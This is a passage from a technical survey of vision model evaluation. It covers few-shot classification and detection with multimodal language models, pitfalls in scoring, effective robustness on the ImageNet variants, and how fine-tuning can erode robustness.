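| InternVL3 | standard | 90.7 | 72.2 | 90.9 |
| | unfamiliar | 50.8 | 49.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | standard | 92.2 | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| | unfamiliar | 47.9 | 64.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | standard | 95.1 | 84.9 | 95.5 |
| | unfamiliar | 57.0 | 76.9 | 79.1 |

Adding examples to a plain prompt lowered every model's score by at least ten points on the standard datasets, but raised the two Qwen models' scores by 17 and 20 points on the unfamiliar ones. The standard benchmarks are therefore a poor test of in-context learning, much as Food101 is a poor test of methods for adapting CLIP.

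Low accuracy without examples may be partly due to unfamiliar names, as with CLIP and the fungi. Many of the yoga poses have Sanskrit names, such as "tittibhasana".

### Comparing two images at a time

The last column of the table shows the procedure that Wang and colleagues propose, DeCoDe. It replaces the single question with one question per example. The model receives one example image and the query image, and has to answer Yes or No to whether they show the same class. The program then reads off the logit of "Yes", the raw score that determines how likely the model is to produce that word next. The score of class n is

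s_n = (1/K) Σ_k logit(Yes | example k of class n, query),

and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

On the unfamiliar datasets, this beats the plain prompt by 23 points for InternVL3 but only 2 for Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models. On the standard datasets, it mostly undoes the harm the examples did.

A good part of the improvement comes from removing a bias towards particular options. Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the plain prompt directly. They ran it a second time without the query image and subtracted the result:

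corrected score of class y = P(y | query, examples) − P(y | examples).

If a model favours option 3 whatever the query shows, the subtraction cancels that preference. On six of the datasets, this correction alone achieved between 61% and 73% of the gain from pairwise questions, depending on the model. Much of the models' apparent inability to learn from examples therefore came from how they choose from a list.

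Accuracy rises further if the question names the kind of thing to compare, such as "yoga pose" instead of "class". This raised Qwen3-VL's average on the unfamiliar datasets from 79.1% to 85.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the precise wording isn't critical as long as it fits the subject, but their results for sign language suggest otherwise. In a version without class names, Qwen3-VL scored 72.6% with the word "class", 86.6% with "sign language" and 59.6% with "Arabic alphabet sign language". A user with one labelled image per class would have no good way to find out which phrase works.

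### Numbers instead of names

Wang and colleagues replaced the class names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on to see what the models learn from the images alone. With the plain prompt, the accuracy of InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL fell to between 23% and 29%, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on class names and make little use of the example images.

Two of their additional experiments point to a narrower conclusion. Moving the query image from the end of the prompt to the beginning raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on three unfamiliar datasets from 26.1% to 67.8%, compared with 78.2% for pairwise questions. The model could evidently match the images, but not when the query came last. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 28% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 80% for the 32-billion-parameter version, using the plain prompt with numbered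 classes on a mix of three standard and three unfamiliar datasets.

Other prompts did worse than guessing, which raises doubts about the scoring. When a version of Qwen3-VL reasoned step by step before answering, it got 2.3% on sign language with numbered classes. Random guessing among the five options would get 20%, so most of its replies probably contained no readable answer. Wang and colleagues limited replies to 600 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off the reasoning before it reached a conclusion.

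Without class names, an ordinary encoder can also do about as well as multimodal models. Wang and colleagues matched each query to the nearest example using features from SigLIP, a far smaller image-text model, and got 72.6% on the unfamiliar datasets. The three multimodal models scored between 68.9% and 74.0% on pairwise questions, before they were given any hint about the subject.

### More examples

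More labelled images nearly always help trained classifiers, but Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's accuracy with the plain prompt fell from 73.9% to 50.2% on three unfamiliar datasets when they increased the number of examples per class from one to five. With pairwise questions and a subject hint, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.8% over the same increase. Each pairwise question covers only one example, so adding examples doesn't lengthen the prompt, but a 5-way, 5-shot task needs 25 questions per query.

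The decline isn't universal. In *Instruction Distillation* (2026), a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, was tested on a different classification dataset, and its accuracy rose from 19% with no examples to 56% with one, 71% with five and 73% with ten. The number of examples a model can use seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the task, so one-shot accuracy doesn't reliably predict five-shot accuracy.

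### Finding objects from a few examples

Object detection is harder than classification because the model must also draw a box around each object. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built *Roboflow100-VL* to test detection on material that is rare on the web, including X-rays and thermal images. The benchmark contains 100 datasets, with 564 classes in total, in seven groups: aerial, document, plants and animals, industrial, medical, sports, and other. Many class names, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball, mean little without an explanation. For the few-shot test, each class comes with ten labelled objects and a written description.

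The metric is mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box,

IoU = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either,

exceeds a threshold. The program sorts the predicted boxes by the model's confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. The final score averages this over the classes and over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

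Average precision depends heavily on the order of the boxes. If an image has two objects and a model draws four boxes, two of them correct, its average precision at a given threshold is 100 if the correct boxes are ranked first and 50 if they are ranked last. Multimodal language models don't normally report a confidence for each box, so poor ranking may explain part of their low scores.

In the tests by Robicheaux and colleagues, example images didn't help much. Qwen2.5-VL scored 7.4 mAP with written instructions and 7.5 with instructions and images. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 13.3 with class names to 9.2 with images. Another table in the paper lists Gemini's class-name score as 5.6, which would mean that images improved its score. The 13.3 figure is more plausible, because on a subset of 20 datasets Gemini scored 15.5 with class names and 10.9 with images. GroundingDINO, a specialised detector,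 rose from 15.7 to 33.3 after fine-tuning on the same ten examples per class.

Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models on the 20-dataset subset, in *DetPO*.

| Model | Class names | Names and instructions | Names, instructions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
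| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Written instructions helped every model. Adding example images then lowered the scores of all the open models, and only Gemini 3 Pro gained from them, by 0.9 points. This gain is too small to show that it learns from example images in general, but its predecessor had lost almost five points on the same datasets.

DetPO, the method that Gare and colleagues propose, uses the examples to write a better description of each class:

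1. The model describes the class from its labelled examples and contrasts it with the other classes.
2. It searches the training images using this description.
3. The program picks out the worst false detections and missed objects.
4. The model sees these mistakes and revises the description to exclude the former and include the latter.
5. After several rounds, the program keeps the description that works best on a small validation set.

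At test time the model receives only text. New prompts with better descriptions raised the larger Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 19.4 mAP. But these prompts also asked for a confidence score for each box, while the baseline gave every box the same score, so the gain can't all be attributed to the descriptions. A further step that changed only the confidence scores raised the result to 21.6, which shows that confidence matters. In this step the model looks at each box again and answers whether it contains the object, and the probability of "yes" becomes the box's confidence.

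Gemini 3 Pro improved by about 2.5 points, to 26.3. Its interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so Gare and colleagues had Qwen3-VL rate Gemini's boxes. The fine-tuned GroundingDINO is still well ahead at 33.4, and the gap is widest on medical images, where it scores 23.3 to Gemini's 3.9. Even 33.4 is far below the 50.1 that the winners of a 2025 competition reached on these 20 datasets.

GroundingDINO's lead probably owes more to its earlier training on detection than to fine-tuning. When Gare and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-VL with LoRA, it reached only 13.2, compared with 17.5 using DetPO and the extra confidence step.

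### How scoring choices move the result

Classification avoids the problem of ranking boxes but has other problems. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured several of them in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, using ImageNet photographs and no example images. Few-shot tests involve most of the same design choices.

The choice of wrong options affects the results most. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o matched the original label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, 90.7% when they were classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the labelled one, and 74.7% when GPT-4o had to choose from all 1,000 classes.

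GPT-4o's 99.6% accuracy overstates how well it recognised the photographs. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 625 photographs, they rejected the original label for 88, either because it was wrong or because the photograph shows no ImageNet class. To reach 99.6%, GPT-4o must have chosen the rejected label for at least 85 of these. The three alternatives were random, so a wrong label that bore some relation to the picture was still the best option.

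A few-shot task with five randomly drawn classes is this easy kind of multiple-choice question. Without any examples, the small Qwen3-VL gets 99.1% on five-way tasks from mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. A version with 235 billion parameters gets only 63.9% when it has to choose among all 1,000 classes. The same caution applies to the 93.8% that *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4. Its tasks have two to four classes from familiar datasets, such as flowers and pets, and always include examples, so the score doesn't show what the examples contributed. Asking the models to justify their answers in formal logic lowered the score to 90.1%.

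The format of the answer matters most for weaker models. On the 625 photographs, replying with a class number instead of a name reduced accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 64.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o. However, models asked for a name sometimes give one that isn't on the list. GPT-4o did so for 5% of images, Qwen3-VL for 11% and LLaVA-OneVision for 27%. Most earlier studies counted these answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to replace each with the most similar name on the list, which added 1.0, 2.9 and 9.3 points respectively. A ranking of models can therefore partly reflect how well they follow instructions.

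Sending several images in one request can also inflate scores if the images are sorted by class. With ten photographs per request, GPT-4o scored 75.8% when the classes were mixed and 86.0% when all ten had the same label. The models tended to repeat one answer for the whole group, which works well when the images share a label.

### Comparison with specialist vision models

These effects complicate any comparison between multimodal language models and dedicated classifiers. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 77.2% on ImageNet with the full list of classes. Model Soups, a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 90.9%, and a version of CLIP scored 84.4%.

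Kisel and colleagues found the same 13.7-point gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, their best classifier, and then scored both against their corrected labels for 625 classes. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while EVA-02's stayed at 90%, which reduced the gap to 7.7 points. The original labels, which favour models trained on ImageNet, therefore accounted for almost half of the gap.

The corrected scores are slightly too high, because any answer counts as right on the 4.3% of images that show no ImageNet class. Excluding those images widens the gap only to 8.0 points. GPT-4o ranks behind all eight encoders and classifiers in the study with or without the correction.

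Ramachandran and colleagues also tested object detection. Since many of the models couldn't give coordinates reliably, the researchers divided each image into a grid, asked the model whether the object appeared in each cell, discarded the empty cells and repeated the process on the rest. All the multimodal models did worse than the specialised detectors. To separate the models' errors from the limits of this procedure, the researchers also ran a specialist under the same constraints and computed the score a model would get if it answered every question correctly. Such controls are rare, and without them a low score may be due to the prompting method.

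### Newer models

Most of these results are for models that have since been superseded, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and none of the studies tests the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may not share these weaknesses. The plain prompt already worked far better with a larger Qwen3-VL, and example images no longer lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

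Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to measuring few-shot learning, though neither uses the N-way, K-shot format. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) contains 102 tasks in which a model must work out a rule or procedure from visual material in the prompt and apply it to new images. GPT-5.4 solved 14.7% of them, or 26.5% with extended reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 19.6% with reasoning. A single missed detail, such as a wrong coordinate, fails the whole task, and the models scored considerably higher when graders gave partial credit. *CLBench-V* (2026) also tests learning from material in the prompt. In its preliminary results for six models, including GPT-5.4, the best score was 0.28 out of 1. These models, too, already have successors, but their low scores suggest that learning from images in the prompt was still difficult in mid-2026 when the task went beyond matching a picture to a class.

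## Reading robustness scores on the ImageNet variants

Developers of encoders usually report robustness as a row of accuracies, one for ImageNet and one for each variant. Siméoni and colleagues published such rows for DINOv3 and eight other encoders. They trained a linear probe on each encoder's frozen features, chose the probe's settings on the ImageNet validation set, and tested the same probe on every variant. Training used all of ImageNet's training labels, about 1,280 photographs per class, so these are not few-shot results. They measure how well a classifier trained on many ordinary photographs classifies other kinds of pictures.

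The table below gives six of the nine encoders and two additions, ViT-22B and Xray-Visual. ViT-22B is a 2023 Google model trained on billions of labelled images. Siméoni and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper and warn that the test procedure was slightly different. Xray-Visual was trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) added it to the same comparison in *Xray-Visual Models*, but ran it on smaller images than the others.

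| Encoder | ImageNet | ReaL | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (different procedure) | 89.5 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 88.6 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIO | 88.0 | 90.3 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
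| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 90.4 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| Xray-Visual | 89.3 | – | 81.4 | 94.4 | 72.9 | 88.9 | 83.8 | – |

From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 10 points on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ObjectNet. DINOv3 makes 9% fewer mistakes than DINOv2 on ImageNet, 38% fewer on ObjectNet and 53% fewer on ImageNet-R. Corruption error fell from 24.1 to 19.6, the lowest of the nine encoders.

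DINOv3 also caught up with the image-text models. Perception Encoder is still ahead on the natural variants, but by at most 2.1 points. Siméoni and colleagues say this is the first time a self-supervised model has matched models trained with labels or captions at image classification, which used to be their strong point.

Siméoni and colleagues released a ready-made ImageNet classifier only for the largest DINOv3, and gave only ReaL scores for the smaller versions. *CanViT* (2026), from an outside group, reports new linear probes for five of the smaller versions, and all five matched or beat the published ReaL scores. This supports the ReaL figures but doesn't test the larger gains on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

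### ImageNet accuracy has levelled off

Siméoni and colleagues also list an earlier Google model, ViT-G from 2022, which scored 89.0% on ImageNet and 69.6% on ObjectNet. Four years later, Xray-Visual scores 89.3% and 83.8%. The procedures differ, so the exact gains are unreliable, but the gap between 14 points on ObjectNet and 0.3 on ImageNet is too large for that to matter much.

Wrong labels probably explain much of this. About 12% of the validation labels are wrong, so a model that always gave the correct answer would score about 88%. To score 89.3%, a model must match the wrong label on at least 1.3% of the images.

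With 50,000 images, the margin of error on an accuracy of 89% is about 0.3 points either way, so chance could explain the order of SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and Xray-Visual on ImageNet. Even with ReaL's corrected labels, the four encoders from AM-RADIO to DINOv3 in the table all score between 90.3% and 90.5%.

Comparisons of newer encoders don't always use linear probes. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026), on a successor to AM-RADIO, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the training images with the most similar features. By this measure, the larger C-RADIOv4 matches or beats DINOv3 on images at least 256 pixels wide. On the same test, a smaller DINOv3 scores higher than the seven-billion-parameter one, so nearest-neighbour and probe scores shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

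### Effective robustness

Some of DINOv3's gain on the variants is what one would expect from any model that is better on ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to remove this part. In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

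ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach at the same standard accuracy.

To find β, they plotted 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness. The points lie close to a straight line if both accuracies are first converted to logits,

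logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75, since the second halves the remaining errors. The scale also keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, which a line through the raw percentages doesn't. The baseline is then

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b,

where w and b come from the fit.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fitted this line to the average accuracy on five variants (V2, R, Sketch, A and ObjectNet) and found w = 0.76 and b = −1.49. It also gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and for two versions of CLIP used zero-shot, which are useful to compare with those of the newer probes.

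| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants | Expected from ImageNet | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75 | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 49.4 | 25.4 |
| AM-RADIO | 88.0 | 76.2 | 50.6 | 25.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.8 | 52.7 | 29.1 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 |
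| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.9 | 51.3 | 30.6 |
| Xray-Visual | 89.3 | 84.3 | 53.1 | 31.2 |

DINOv3's average on the variants is about 7 points higher than DINOv2's. According to the baseline, 2 of these points come from better ImageNet accuracy, and the other 5 are a gain in effective robustness.

The size of these figures is uncertain. The baseline models date from 2020 or earlier, and probably none of them reached an ImageNet accuracy of 88% or 89%, so using the line there means extrapolating. The line also fits ImageNet-A poorly, because Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it and stronger ones improve steeply. The 5-point difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is more reliable than the 30.6, because both models are compared with nearly the same part of the line.

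High effective robustness doesn't make a model the best choice. The larger CLIP has the highest effective robustness in the table, yet DINOv3 is 13 points more accurate on ImageNet and 10 points more accurate on the variants. CLIP scores high partly because its ImageNet accuracy is low for a model of its ability. Taori and colleagues therefore pair this metric with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a training technique is added to a model. A technique that lowers both ImageNet and shifted accuracy can still increase effective robustness, but its relative robustness will be negative.

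Most of the methods available in 2020 failed by these two standards. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models with built-in protections, such as training on deliberately distorted images, and few rose above the line on natural variants. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several variants, but it didn't always work. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

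### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on several pairs of datasets, with more than 3,000 trained models in all. They used a transformation very similar to the logit. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, R-squared was 0.996. For satellite photographs from later years than the training images, it was 0.984. Longer training, more data from the same source and different settings all moved models along the line. Even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks.

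In these cases, anyone who improves ordinary accuracy also improves shifted accuracy, by a predictable amount. But the pattern isn't universal, and Miller and colleagues report several exceptions:

- **Tissue slides.** The task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.
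- **Image noise.** On small photographs (CIFAR-10), accuracy under fog followed the line closely, but accuracy under some other corruptions, notably Gaussian noise, did not.
- **Wildlife cameras.** Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch another, with R-squared values of 0.88 and 0.54. With a different division of the original images into training and test sets, the relationship was weaker still.

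*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. For example, a model might use incidental details to memorise wrong labels. Its ordinary accuracy needn't suffer if the test labels are also noisy, or if those details go with the answer in the test set, but its accuracy on shifted images would fall. ImageNet has plenty of wrong labels, but the large studies have still found a positive correlation on its natural variants.

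A close fit across models from AlexNet to the best of 2020 is also little help in choosing between two good models. The encoders a user would consider today score within about two points of each other on ImageNet, so the line predicts nearly the same accuracy for all of them on the shifted test sets.

### Which ordinary accuracy?

ImageNet accuracy is a natural reference for models trained on ImageNet, but the right reference for models trained on web images is less obvious. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared standard ImageNet classifiers with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 to measure shifted accuracy. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when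 the reference test was drawn from YFCC. In each case, the unfamiliar reference test lowered the group's reference score and with it the score expected on ImageNetV2, so the group's actual ImageNetV2 score looked better by comparison.

Their solution is to use both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

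They then repeated the comparison for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four ImageNet variants fell from 6.0 points with one reference to 0.0 with two. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation among models, and the two reference accuracies together accounted for 98%. For larger LAION models that they had not used to fit the plane, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3.

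Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the comparison allows for their training data. The models' higher accuracy on paintings and sketches is still useful, but this suggests it comes from training data that resembles the variants more closely than ImageNet does, rather than from a general ability to cope with the unfamiliar. Crabbé and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this explanation. CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs and their original captions had no effective robustness, so captions alone don't produce it.

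The values of about 30 points for DINOv3 and Xray-Visual use ImageNet as the only reference, so the same objection applies to them. The correction requires a test set drawn from each model's training data, which is private, so nobody outside the companies can apply it. The values are best read as accuracy gains of unknown origin, especially while it is unclear how unfamiliar the variants still are to such models.

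### Two encoders with the same ImageNet score

AM-RADIO and DINOv3 score 88.0% and 88.4% on ImageNet, so a buyer comparing only these scores would consider them interchangeable. Their accuracies on the other tests show how much information each test can add. The label estimates are Volkov and colleagues' minimum figures.

| Test | DINOv3's lead over AM-RADIO | Best score in the first table | Labels that are wrong |
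|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 0.1 | 90.9 | no estimate |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 89.5 | about 12% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.2 | 83.2 | at least 4% |
| Sketch | 4.2 | 72.9 | at least 6% |
| ImageNet-A | 5.6 | 89.0 | at least 6% |
| ImageNet-R | 7.3 | 94.4 | at least 1.5% |
| ObjectNet | 10.6 | 83.8 | at least 2% |

The two encoders differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet, which predicts a 0.7-point difference in their averages over the five natural variants. The actual difference is 5.8 points. ObjectNet separates the two encoders best, and with more than 18,000 images its margin of error is only about 0.6 points. Among the tests with few wrong labels, it also has the most room for improvement. ImageNet-R separates them well too, but Xray-Visual's error rate on it is already only 5.6%, and wrong labels could account for more than a quarter of those errors. Comparing models on ImageNetV2 mostly gives the same result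 as comparing them on ImageNet.

ObjectNet is sensitive, but its scores don't show why DINOv3 is better. DINOv3 may handle random backgrounds and viewpoints better, or its training data may have included more household objects in odd positions. It is also several times larger than AM-RADIO, but size alone can't explain its score, because Web-DINO also has seven billion parameters and scores only 69.7%. AM-RADIO was trained to reproduce the features of several older encoders, including DINOv2, which may explain why its ObjectNet score is only two points above DINOv2's.

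Robustness can differ widely even between models trained on the same data. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 network designs, all trained on ImageNet. In groups of 1,000 designs, the gap between the best and worst accuracy averaged 1.39 points on ImageNet and 3.8 points on shifted images, reaching 11.85 on one kind of shift. Designs with longer feature vectors generally did better. Two designs picked at random would usually be much closer than the best and worst. The designs were also parts of three large networks and shared their weights, which may have made them more alike than separately trained ones.

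ImageNet-A and corruption error help distinguish SigLIP 2 from Perception Encoder. The two models are tied on ImageNet-R, at 92.2%, and nearly tied on ImageNet, V2 and Sketch, but Perception Encoder is 4.4 points better on ImageNet-A and has a corruption error of 22.7, against 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Across the nine encoders that Siméoni and colleagues tested themselves, the ranking by ObjectNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy and 0.45 with the ranking by corruption error (lowest error first). Nine encoders are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Still, DINOv2 has a lower corruption error than SigLIP 2 but trails it by 12 points on ObjectNet, so a single average over all variants would hide differences that matter to users. Taori and colleagues had already found among older models that robustness to digital distortions was at best a weak guide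 to robustness on natural images.

### What goes with robustness

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this question, but it uses older models. It evaluates 326 publicly available models on nine qualities, including two kinds of robustness to shifted images. Corruption robustness is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on ImageNet. Out-of-domain robustness is the geometric mean of the same ratio for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three other image sets (stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes).

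They compared groups of similar models that differ in one respect. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 scan an image with small filters, while transformers divide it into patches and relate every patch to every other. ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,800 classes.

| Comparison | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption robustness | Out-of-domain robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
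| Convolutional networks, ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 82 → 84 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Transformers, ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 81 → 84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 81 → 81 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Labels only → self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 81 → 84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Labels only → self-supervised, linear probe | 81 → 75 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
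| Labels only → image-text, zero-shot | 81 → 74 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Transformers do better on both measures, and out-of-domain robustness improves with image-text training and with self-supervised training followed by fine-tuning. These are the clearest results, with differences significant at the usual 5% level. Hesse and colleagues also mark differences at the 20% level, but with about 90 comparisons, we would expect about 18 to reach that level by chance.

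A ratio of 1.00, or even the 1.04 that CLIP's larger version reaches, doesn't necessarily mean that image-text models lose nothing on drawings and silhouettes. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, which can make the right answer easier to find, and zero-shot models start from a lower ImageNet accuracy. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring what they lose. The same models gained nothing in corruption robustness, which fits SigLIP 2's results in the DINOv3 comparison, though Perception Encoder shows that an image-text model can do well on both kinds of test.

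Self-supervised encoders with linear probes did poorly in the survey, but DINOv3 does very well with a linear probe. The self-supervised encoders in the survey are older and mostly far smaller, so the finding about linear probes needs a new test before it is applied to current encoders.

Nineteen models retrained with a longer, more modern recipe kept an ImageNet accuracy of 80%, but their corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06, which would mean they fail on about 95% of corrupted images. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe overfits to ordinary photographs, but an error in the evaluation could also produce a score this low, so the result needs checking.

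Their overall score, QUBA, combines all nine qualities. For each quality i, it takes the model's score s_i, subtracts the mean μ_i of the surveyed models and divides by their standard deviation σ_i. The result is a weighted average:

QUBA = Σ w_i (s_i − μ_i)/σ_i / Σ w_i.

A score of 1 means that a model is on average one standard deviation better than the typical model. The mean and standard deviation exclude the top and bottom 10% of models. They stay fixed when new models appear, so old and new scores remain comparable. The best model, a version of EVA-02, scores 1.08.

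QUBA measures more than robustness. In the standard weighting, corruption and out-of-domain robustness each contribute one eighteenth of the total, while having few parameters contributes one sixth. The larger version of CLIP ranks 243rd of 326 despite its outstanding out-of-domain robustness, mainly because it is large and its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. A user who cares most about unusual images can change the weights or look at the separate columns.

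### Losses from everyday edits

High scores on the variants don't mean that ordinary image processing has become harmless. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, changes of brightness and several blurs, to images for four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders. They measured how far the features moved. For one image and one kind of edit, they computed the features at five strengths and found

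R = (1 − smallest cosine similarity between any two versions) / 2.

The value is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if two versions point in opposite directions. A second measure, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions, gave the same conclusions. All six encoders produced clearly different features for edited copies of the same picture, and the transformers were more stable than the convolutional networks of similar size.

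Movement alone isn't a fault, because fog and brightness are real properties of a picture, and an encoder that ignored them would be useless for tasks that depend on them. The measure also uses the two versions that differ most, so it describes the worst case. But the edits also reduced accuracy. Glass blur, which scatters nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

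Average accuracy on edited images fell roughly in a straight line as R rose. R itself needs no labels, so after fitting the line on a labelled sample, someone with blurred or heavily compressed photographs could use it to estimate which ones an encoder is likely to get wrong. Liu and colleagues also reduced the movement by fine-tuning the encoder, without making it less useful for other tasks. They didn't test DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, whose corruption errors of 19.6 and 30.0 suggest that the losses still depend heavily on the encoder.

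## Checking whether robustness survives training on few examples

The robustness scores in the previous section are for zero-shot classifiers or for probes trained on about 1,280 photographs per class. Adapting the same encoder with 16 photographs per class produces a different classifier, which may be less robust. Few-shot benchmarks such as FewTrans don't test for this.

### How adaptation can lose robustness

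Suppose a user fine-tunes CLIP on a few photographs of lemons and other fruit. Training adjusts the weights to classify these photographs better. Those changes can also affect CLIP's features for drawings of lemons, but the examples include no drawings, so the training loss doesn't rise if those features get worse. Accuracy on other photographs may not fall either.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) traces part of the damage to the new classifier on top of the encoder, which usually starts with random weights. While the classifier is learning, fine-tuning also changes the encoder and distorts features that were already good. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning scored on average 2% higher than a linear probe on ordinary images but 7% lower on shifted ones. The proposed remedy, LP-FT, trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole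 model. It beat plain fine-tuning by 1% on ordinary images and 10% on shifted ones.

Later results for LP-FT are less favourable. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to one style of picture, such as sketches, and tested it on others, such as paintings. LP-FT averaged 60.0%, plain fine-tuning 61.5% and a linear probe 62.4%. CLIP's classifier can start from class-name vectors instead of random weights, which may leave LP-FT little to improve. On satellite images, *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that LP-FT reduced the damage from fine-tuning but still did worse than a probe on the frozen encoder.

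### The test procedure

Testing for lost robustness takes four steps:

1. Measure the unadapted model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images.
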